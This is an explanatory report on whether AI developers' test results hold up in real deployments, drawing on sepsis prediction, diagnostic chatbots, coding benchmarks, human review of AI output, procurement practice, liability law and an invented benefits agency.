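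In reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. A further argument for model-level tests is that some faults are likely to appear in every setting. A model that invents text when a page is illegible will probably do so in every office that scans old letters, and its developer can find and fix the fault before anyone buys the product. Both sides can agree that the model and the setting matter, but they disagree about how much each contributes, which researchers can measure.

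### A sepsis alarm in two versions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was much simpler than a language model and performed only one task, so its test results should have carried over to new hospitals more easily than a chatbot's.

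Epic's test results for its sepsis model did not carry over well to the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays there. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

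One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic had therefore tested the model against a different outcome from the one the hospital cared about. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so some of its measured accuracy could have come from doctors already suspecting an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other validations of this version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, which range from slightly worse than guessing to good.

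Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The independent AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, so by this measure the developer's tests predicted the results in use.

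| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The numbers that a ward would work with still differed widely between hospitals. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, 41 had sepsis. An alert at a score of 14 caught about 25 of them, but it also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163, so only 25 of the 188 flagged patients (13%) had sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer there. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

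The study also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and before they had a blood count, because Epic advises that the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own records, so the study can't show how well an untuned copy would have worked. The developer's figures held up after this tuning, for a narrow prediction with an agreed definition of the outcome. Buyers of an unmodified hosted model usually haven't tuned it on their own data.

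### The same model with different users

Developers often test medical models on written cases that contain the relevant facts, but a real patient may not know which facts are relevant. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) in which models working directly from the written cases had a diagnostic accuracy of about 95%, a figure a developer could have published in good faith. When members of the public described the cases to the models, accuracy fell to about 35%. Breda and colleagues attribute most of the fall to people leaving out information or describing it wrongly.

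Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, tested whether an AI assistant would diagnose users more accurately if it interviewed them better. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users described their symptoms to one of five versions of the assistant, assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were on average 28% more accurate. The researchers counted a response as accurate if the assistant's five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant had received from a clinician. A buyer could not have learned of this difference from a score for the underlying model, because all five versions used the same one.

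When the assistant asked its own questions, its accuracy changed little with a new population. The correct diagnosis was among its five suggestions 77.7% of the time for the Fitbit users and 72.6% of the time for a panel of 1,509 people from the general US public, who had a noticeably different mix of illnesses. The diagnoses were self-reported and an automated rater produced the figures, but the result is still evidence that a test of a complete product can predict its results with other users.

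These trials did not use 2026 models, which may ask better questions without special instructions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 health conversations collected from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, some of them with the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers had another AI model rate the answers, and it rated about one conversation in five as high-risk. When they also gave that model what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for instance, may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general point in an area where they had not emphasized it.

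The high-risk share also rose with each model generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria. This doesn't prove the newer models gave worse advice, because the researchers did not assign users to models at random, and people may bring harder questions to a model they trust more. No clinician checked the ratings either.

A developer may also test the model through a different interface from the one the deployer uses. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found systematic differences between the health answers given through an API and those given through consumer chatbots. Most evaluations use the API, so an agency with chatbot licences may be relying on tests of a somewhat different product.

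### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a useful comparison between automated tests of an AI's work and an experienced person's decision about whether to use it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real faults from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

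The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

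METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since it gave them no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. OpenAI warns in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated by overlap with training data.

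Failing the tests predicted the maintainers' decisions much better than passing them did. METR also had maintainers review a small set of failed fixes, covering 27 faults. The tests had rejected an acceptable fix for only one of these faults. A buyer could likewise drop models that score badly on a developer's tests and treat a good score as a reason to start its own trial.

Acceptance by a reviewer is also an imperfect measure of success. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 AI-written bug fixes that projects had accepted, which found that acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

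### Errors that pass from one system to the next

A developer usually tests its model alone, but the benefits assistant also depends on a scanner and a search tool. Suppose the scanner loses 1% of important letters, the search tool misses 2% of the rest, and the model omits 2% of those it receives. The chance that an important letter reaches the summary is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 95%. The assistant therefore loses about 5% of important letters, although no single part loses more than 2% of those that reach it.

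This calculation assumes the failures are independent, which they may not be. A scanner that misreads a claim number could cause the search tool to fetch another person's file, and the model would then accurately summarise the wrong file. A later step can also correct an earlier error, for example if the model flags that the name on a letter doesn't match the claim.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls such interactions cascades and argues that auditors should examine them directly. It gives the hypothetical example of an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to that crisis. The employee's momentary stress is then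 formally reported to the employer. The language model could pass every test its developer gave it and still write that response, because the classification it received was wrong.

Neumann and Singh illustrate the problem but do not measure how often it happens. An agency can run old files through its whole system to check whether the system loses letters. To find out which part lost them, it may also need other companies' records.

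### How many errors reviewers catch

Many rules rely on a person to catch what the tests miss. Aviation rules, for example, let engineers use an unqualified tool if someone verifies its output. The rate of errors that reach the public then depends on both the model and the reviewer. If a model makes errors at rate e and the reviewer catches a share c of them, the rate that gets through is e × (1 − c). Suppose a developer publishes an error rate of 2%, and the model has that rate in two offices. In the office where reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 0.2% would get through, while in the office where they catch 20%, 1.6% would.

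Experiments suggest that reviewers can miss many of an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these figures don't carry over directly to a real clinic.

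*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which found that correct AI advice helped them greatly but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. This is a problem for the benefits agency, whose officers can find a missing letter only by reading the whole file.

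The most detailed evidence from real patients comes from two clinics in Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers write a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's comments on it and revise it if they wished. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient. The researchers had told the health workers that the advice might be wrong and to follow only what they agreed with.

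The health workers were poor at telling good advice from bad. In the study, they followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, and about 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Yet they said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they reported an error by the model in only 0.5%. Although the physician's plan is an imperfect standard and the researchers used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations, a clinic that relied on its staff's reports to judge whether the tool worked would have been badly misled.

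Better-trained reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so its score overstated how well physicians would do with its help.

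*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI help did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An agency can therefore reasonably hope that an assistant will improve its officers' work, but it shouldn't assume that an officer and an assistant together will be more reliable than the better of the two alone.

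### A study that could settle the question

Where test results held up, the tasks were narrow and had answers that someone could later check, such as whether a patient developed sepsis. Little comparable evidence exists for open-ended work such as summarising a claim file. A study of that work would need several models and several agencies, because researchers can't separate the effects of the model and the setting using one agency's results.

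Suppose that five models each summarise closed claim files from ten agencies. Officers decide some of the claims with a summary and others without one, at random. The result for each pairing of a model and an agency can be written as:

result = overall average + model effect + agency effect + interaction

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does across all the agencies, and the agency effect is how much easier or harder an agency's files are for every model. The interaction is whatever remains, as when one model is better with handwriting and another with long files.

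If the interaction were small and the model effects matched the developers' published scores, O'Keefe's side would have the stronger argument. The best model in the developers' tests would be the best nearly everywhere, and each agency would need only a short trial to learn its own error rate. If the interaction were large, a model's rank in one agency would be a poor predictor of its rank in the next, and no central test could replace local ones.

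A test's result could depend on who judges it. In the Nigerian study, academic doctors who only read the notes rated the plans for 59 patients and found errors about 16 percentage points less often after the model's comments. The physicians who had examined those patients found a difference of about 4 points, which could have been chance. For benefit claims, experienced officers should therefore read each whole file and record the correct decision before they see any summary.

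The study would also need about 770 files from each agency to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if a model omitted an important letter from 1% of files at one agency and 3% at another. The agencies could keep those files private and run each new model on them, but they would need officers who had not seen the files before.

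## Whether deployers can check, and who pays when nobody does

To run a local trial, a deployer needs enough information to know what to test, staff who can design the test and interpret the results, and enough bargaining power to get what it needs from the supplier. It also needs a reason to spend the money. One view is that the fear of being sued provides that reason, so no rule about testing is necessary.

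### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers one point for each of 100 items of information they adequately disclose. The 2025 edition has 34 items on how the developer built the model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on their own practices. For six of the 13 companies they scored, they gathered public information themselves, using AI agents to search and then checking everything the agents found.

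The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The researchers had changed the questions and added new companies, which could explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36.

A low score matters to a deployer only if the missing information would help it. Developers disclose least about four areas, and the agency that decides disability benefit claims could do without information about two of them.

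| Least disclosed areas | Would the information help the benefits agency? |
|---|---|
| Training data | Partly. It could show whether the model learned from documents like claim files, and whether a high test score reflects memorised answers |
| Computing power used in training | No. It has no bearing on whether a summary is complete |
| How customers use the model | Yes. It could show how many of them summarise medical files |
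| Effects on the economy | Very little |

The Index also covers details that a deployer needs more, such as a log of changes, the rules for naming and retiring versions, and quantization. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run, and it can change the model's answers.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. A developer can therefore publish most of this information and still compete for business customers.

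Most deployers buy from an integrator, which could fill some of the gaps with its own tests. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that a coalition of US state and local governments wrote for AI vendors. Vendors usually explained their product's purpose well. But 21 of the forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products.

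Some vendors would not say more because they feared competitors would get the forms through public-records requests. They might tell a buyer more in private. Others had built on a foundation model and could not see its training data. A more demanding form could get integrators to report their own tests, but not what their suppliers withhold.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best figures on whether deployers check AI come from US hospitals. Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey about predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. The University of Minnesota reported that about 65% of the hospitals used such models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

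Hospitals that had built their own tools tested them more often than hospitals that used models from their electronic-records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. One would expect this if buyers relied on the seller's checks. But hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more often, so the difference may reflect money and expertise more than misplaced trust.

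Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that the share of hospitals evaluating most or all of their predictive models rose from 2023 to 2024, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. In 2024, 58% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models after deployment.

Hospitals tend to do either all of these checks or none. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) counted the answers to the 2024 survey slightly differently and found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most of their models, while 33% did none. One person answered for each hospital, and a "yes" could mean a careful study or a quick look at a dashboard, so the actual rate of good testing is probably lower.

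Three-quarters of hospitals told Chang and colleagues that more than one group was accountable for evaluating these models, and a quarter named four groups. Several groups may catch more problems than a single group would, but each may also assume that another has done the evaluation.

Generative AI has since spread faster than the evidence about testing it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. The share using it within their electronic records, the only use that the 2024 survey counted, rose from 32% to 61% in a year. A third of all hospitals used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from third-party developers and 29% had developed some themselves, probably by adapting a commercial model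 in most cases. The survey did not cover whether anyone had tested these tools locally.

Hospitals' experience with checking predictive models may not help them check generative AI, because a patient's later health can show whether a sepsis score was right but seldom shows what an AI-written summary left out. Some hospitals also started using generative AI without a habit of testing models. Of those that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models, 28% already used generative AI in 2024.

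Record-keeping is weak too. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days. It also notes that a federal rule proposed in December 2025 would drop the requirement for certified health software to provide model cards for its AI, which would leave hospitals with less information to start from.

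### How cities buy AI

Local governments generally have fewer specialists than hospitals. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves and depended on vendors.

Some employees did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false information with the vendor. Others asked good questions but could not use the answers. A privacy manager said her department requested a statistic on a model's performance, then had no way to tell whether the number was good. A standard form does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

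Many purchases also escaped review because they were cheap. Cities commonly let staff buy inexpensive things on a government card, and one city's generative AI pilot cost $5. A nearly free chatbot can summarise a medical file as badly as an expensive one, so price is a worse guide to which purchases need review for AI than for office supplies. Cities also acquired AI as a gift or by adopting another government's contract. In most of these cases nobody negotiated terms. Even in a formal purchase, a city often had to sign the contract before it could try the product.

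Seven of the 19 employees interviewed thought that vendors should monitor and audit performance, but vendors often provided no evaluations once a system was in use. Only four described evaluating systems on their own. One of them worked on a gunshot detector whose vendor neither shared results nor explained how to measure them, so her department created its own measures. Cities can therefore evaluate systems without much help, at least when the system has a single function and staff have time.

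The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. Small towns are probably less prepared. Cities may also have learned a lot since 2024, partly by sharing forms and advice.

### A certificate that the signer cannot check

Knowledge and skill are of limited use to a buyer whose supplier will not negotiate. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the first draft of GSA's AI clause, the company would have had to certify that the developer of the tool's underlying model complied with every requirement. But its agreement with that developer is a standard online contract that it accepted with a click and cannot change.

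A false certificate could expose a company to heavy liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and each invoice could count as a separate claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf, and Baker Botts reports 1,297 new cases of this kind in fiscal year 2025. The firm warns that whoever sues will target the company that holds the contract, "not the one controlling the technology."

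GSA later narrowed the clause, but the imbalance does not depend on its wording. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that signs without asking questions is taking a risk. It therefore has a reason to ask the developer for evidence, but it cannot make the developer reply. If the developer doesn't, the company may leave the federal market or sign without the evidence, and the government gets no extra check either way.

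Cen and colleagues point out that when a few organisations control resources such as computing power and data, they can set the terms of access for everyone else. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how public buyers often cannot negotiate effectively with large technology firms, and how vendors use trade-secret protection to keep their data and methods hidden.

A buyer can still refuse a product if its own rules allow. Johnson and colleagues describe an official whose city required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary", she turned the product down. Reviewers in other cities could not block purchases, which went ahead despite similar answers from vendors. Refusing is also harder after the contract is signed. Several cities relied on office software and struggled to switch off its new AI features.

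### Who can claim under the EU's new product rules

When deployers cannot or do not check a model, the threat of paying for harm might make the supplier check it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The 1985 directive it replaces left room for argument over whether software was a product. The new one counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, so it should cover hosted models. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

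If a faulty model makes an integrator's product defective, the injured person can claim from the integrator, the model's developer (as the maker of a component) or both, and either may have to pay the full amount. The developer can avoid liability if the fault lies in the integrator's design or instructions. This resembles dividing the work through written assumptions, except that a court would decide the division after the harm. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it is liable as its manufacturer.

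A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts also consider reasonably foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A developer that changes a hosted model without notice can therefore still be liable if the change makes a product dangerous.

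Only people, not organisations, can claim under the Directive. The harm must be death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't solely for professional use, or the loss of data that isn't for professional use. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself, although national law may allow a claim.

| Harm | Claim under the Directive? |
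|---|---|
| A defective chest-pain app reassures a patient who is having a heart attack, and the delay causes injury | Yes |
| A faulty update destroys someone's family photographs | Yes |
| An assistant drops a letter and a claimant loses a benefit | No, unless the error also causes a listed harm, such as psychological illness |
| A screening tool rejects job applicants because of their age | No, not for the discrimination itself |
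| An agency spends a month correcting bad summaries | No, because the agency is not a natural person |

The Directive makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant has shown that what is presumed is likely. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

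These rules give the maker of the chest-pain app and its model supplier a strong reason to test, but they give little reason to an organisation that only uses a product, because the Directive does not make ordinary deployers liable.

### Cases against deployers and suppliers

Deployers can also be liable under other law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The case was unusually easy to prove because the passenger had a screenshot of the false statement. As a small-claims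 decision, it does not bind other courts.

An American lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a health insurer, is a closer parallel to the benefits agency. Patients' families allege that the company used a prediction tool to deny coverage for care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith, but dismissed their other claims, mainly because federal Medicare law displaced those claims. The families could rely on their insurance contracts, but a person claiming a public benefit usually has no contract with anyone involved.

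In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a software supplier, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him and other job applicants. Blycha and colleagues note that in July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

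Mobley's argument works against Workday because employers allegedly handed part of their hiring to it. The argument would be harder to use against a foundation-model developer that only sold a screening firm access to its model, since the employers would have delegated nothing to the developer.

State governments can sue without waiting for an individual to trace a loss. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. If California wins, developers will have more reason to guard against dangerous behaviour, but not necessarily more reason to prevent incomplete summaries.

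### What supplier contracts leave with the customer

Contracts decide how much of a loss a deployer can pass back to its supplier. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 had a similar pattern:

- **Indemnified:** The developer would defend customers against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property, with exceptions.
- **Disclaimed:** It did not promise that answers would be accurate.
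- **Left to the customer:** The customer had to judge whether the output suited its use, including whether a person should review it.
- **Capped:** For most other claims, the developer's total liability was limited to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

Such terms leave the deployer responsible for validation and for most of the cost of a mistake. Suppose the benefits agency pays $30 a month for each of 200 licences, or $72,000 a year. If bad summaries cost five claimants $15,000 each, their combined loss of $75,000 exceeds the cap.

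A large customer may get better terms. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues about negotiating whether a vendor would cover the city if someone sued the city for bias. Another city could not reach a vendor and found that its contract allowed only five support calls. When staff buy a tool with a government card, the standard terms apply.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit would make anyone check

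There is a serious argument for relying on liability instead of compulsory checks. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that private parties often know more than regulators about the risks of their own activities and the cost of reducing them. If they have to pay for the harm they cause, they will take precautions that cost less than the harm avoided and skip the rest. An agency using AI assistants would then test one that summarises medical files but not one that drafts press releases, without needing a rule to distinguish them.

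Shavell also noted that this breaks down when those responsible can escape being sued. As an invented example, suppose an agency could spend $50,000 on an evaluation that would prevent 20 wrongful refusals, each costing a claimant $15,000. The evaluation is worthwhile because it would prevent $300,000 of harm. But if only one claimant in ten discovers the error and wins full compensation, the agency can expect to pay $30,000, so it saves money by not testing.

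One in ten may be too high. A person who receives a refusal by post may not know that the officer used a summary, let alone that the summary omitted a letter. The EU's rules on disclosing evidence help only someone who already suspects the product. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts cannot trace responsibility through chains of AI agents without new technical records. They propose a system to provide such records, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but responsibility in the benefits case would be hard to trace even with only one model involved.

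Courts could multiply damages to make up for the people who never sue, as the False Claims Act does to some extent. That act also lets an employee sue before any victim discovers the harm. But it punishes false claims for payment, and a supplier that never promised complete summaries has not made a false claim by delivering incomplete ones.

Even a claimant who traces the error may be able to sue only the deployer. The claimant has no contract with the integrator or the developer, and without one, American negligence law often does not compensate purely financial loss. If the deployer has to pay, the liability cap in its own contract limits what it can recover from the supplier, so the supplier bears little of the cost.

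A public body that deploys a model may be immune from suits for damages. People can sue the US government for damages only where it has consented. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let people seek damages from officials who had allegedly violated their rights in cutting off their disability benefits. Those people could still appeal and recover the benefits they were owed. A federal benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim therefore usually pays only what it already owed, and only to people who appeal, so it has almost no incentive to test the model.

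State law can be more generous. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. In 2022, seven years after the lawsuit began, the state's supreme court ruled that victims could seek damages from the agency for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Many victims had lost wages or tax refunds in the meantime.

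Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor has a defence against liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The Supreme Court suggested that the defence would not cover a feature of a stock helicopter that an official had ordered by model number. A company that sells the Pentagon an unmodified commercial model may therefore be easier to sue than one that builds a model to the Pentagon's specifications, and so have more reason to test its model.

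## What a deployer should verify: a worked example

Contracts and the threat of lawsuits give many deployers little reason to test a model. Some organisations, such as NASA and the large American banks, check the software they buy anyway, because their own rules or supervisors call for it.

NASA's *SWE-027*, a software engineering requirement, sets six conditions for any component a project buys or reuses. The project must identify what the component has to do, obtain instructions for using it, settle the legal rights, plan for future support, verify and validate the component for its intended use, and plan regular reviews of the defects the vendor reports. The component must be verified and validated to the same level as similar software written for the project. The same conditions apply to unmodified commercial products, modified ones and open-source code.

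NASA also took part in the 2009 rulemaking that waived some legal requirements for COTS suppliers. That waiver is compatible with SWE-027 because it reduces suppliers' paperwork, while SWE-027 specifies what NASA's own engineers should check.

Under NASA's guidance, a project using a commercial operating system needs to test only the features it uses, in its own environment, and not every claim the vendor makes, which keeps the work manageable. It should disable any other functions or show that they are safe. It can rely on outside certification, even from the FAA, only as far as engineers judge that it fits NASA's use. The project must write its test plan before buying the system, while it can still choose another product.

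### Banks and the models they buy

Banks buy many of the statistical models they use for work such as scoring borrowers. On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of such models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but applies the same principles to models a bank buys as to those it builds. The bank should validate the product itself or through an outside party, learn what it can about the design and development data, and keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The regulators add that similar models can carry different risks at different banks.

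This guidance is much weaker than NASA's rule. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to determine suitable controls through their own risk management. The exclusion is understandable, but it covers the bought models that are hardest to validate.

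The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4, partly fills the gap with a framework for bank examiners. The title is a recent executive order's term for artificial intelligence. The framework's main idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm grows, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks but indicates what examiners may ask about.

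### An invented agency and its assistant

The benefits agency with the summarising assistant is invented, as are the workloads, test results and costs below. Suppose the agency decides 60,000 disability claims a year, and the assistant runs on a hosted model whose weights nobody has changed.

Real agencies are working on similar tools. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes funding for the US Social Security Administration to improve several systems, including one that analyses medical language. Horton's *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* (2026) reports that a proposed assistant for British benefits caseworkers won £50,000 of technical support. Social Security processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog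 for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026), so even a 0.1% error rate would affect 2,300 claims, and a 1% rate would affect 23,000.

Supporters of exemption would let the hypothetical agency rely on the fact that the product is sold commercially. The agency would check the price, the licence and perhaps the security, then start using the assistant, though a federal agency would probably still have to test it under M-25-21.

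If the integrator were responsible for every component, the software firm would test the whole assistant on disability files. The agency would confirm that it was buying the tested version, follow the instructions and report faults. If the agency had built the assistant itself, it would be the integrator and would also have to do the firm's work.

If the duty lay with the developer, the agency would read the published results and keep to the model's intended uses, but would not run its own tests. If the parties shared the duty, the agency would compare its files and working practices with the supplier's written assumptions and test wherever they differed.

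The agency's file is closest to the divided approach. It also includes a test that the agency would run even if every stated assumption seemed to hold, because the supplier may have left one out.

### The use, the worst error and the product

The file starts with one sentence on the use: the assistant summarises medical evidence, without recommending a decision, for an officer who reads that evidence and decides the claim. The file then describes the worst credible error, in which the assistant leaves out a letter that would have changed the result, the officer refuses the claim, and the claimant either goes without income for a year while appealing or never appeals.

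The agency decides what to count by naming the worst error, because a score that gave a misspelt doctor's name the same weight as a letter missing from the evidence would be useless. It counts "serious omissions", meaning evidence left out that could have changed the decision. It counts invented evidence separately, because that is more likely than an omission to lead to a wrong approval.

The agency then has to describe the product precisely enough to tell whether next month's assistant is the one it tested. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording the model's name and release, how the customer accesses it, and any restrictions on its use. It also treats instructions, document indexes and connected tools as versioned items, with a record of who changed each one and when.

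In one of their hypothetical cases, a health system finds that patients with abnormal test results did not get timely follow-up, and suspects an assistant that drafts visit notes. Investigators cannot tell whether the assistant contributed unless they know which version and instructions were running at each visit. The benefits agency would have the same problem with a disputed refusal, so it should store every summary with the model's version name and a configuration number. The software firm may want to keep its instructions secret, but it can still number them and tell the agency when the number changes.

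### The supplier's evidence

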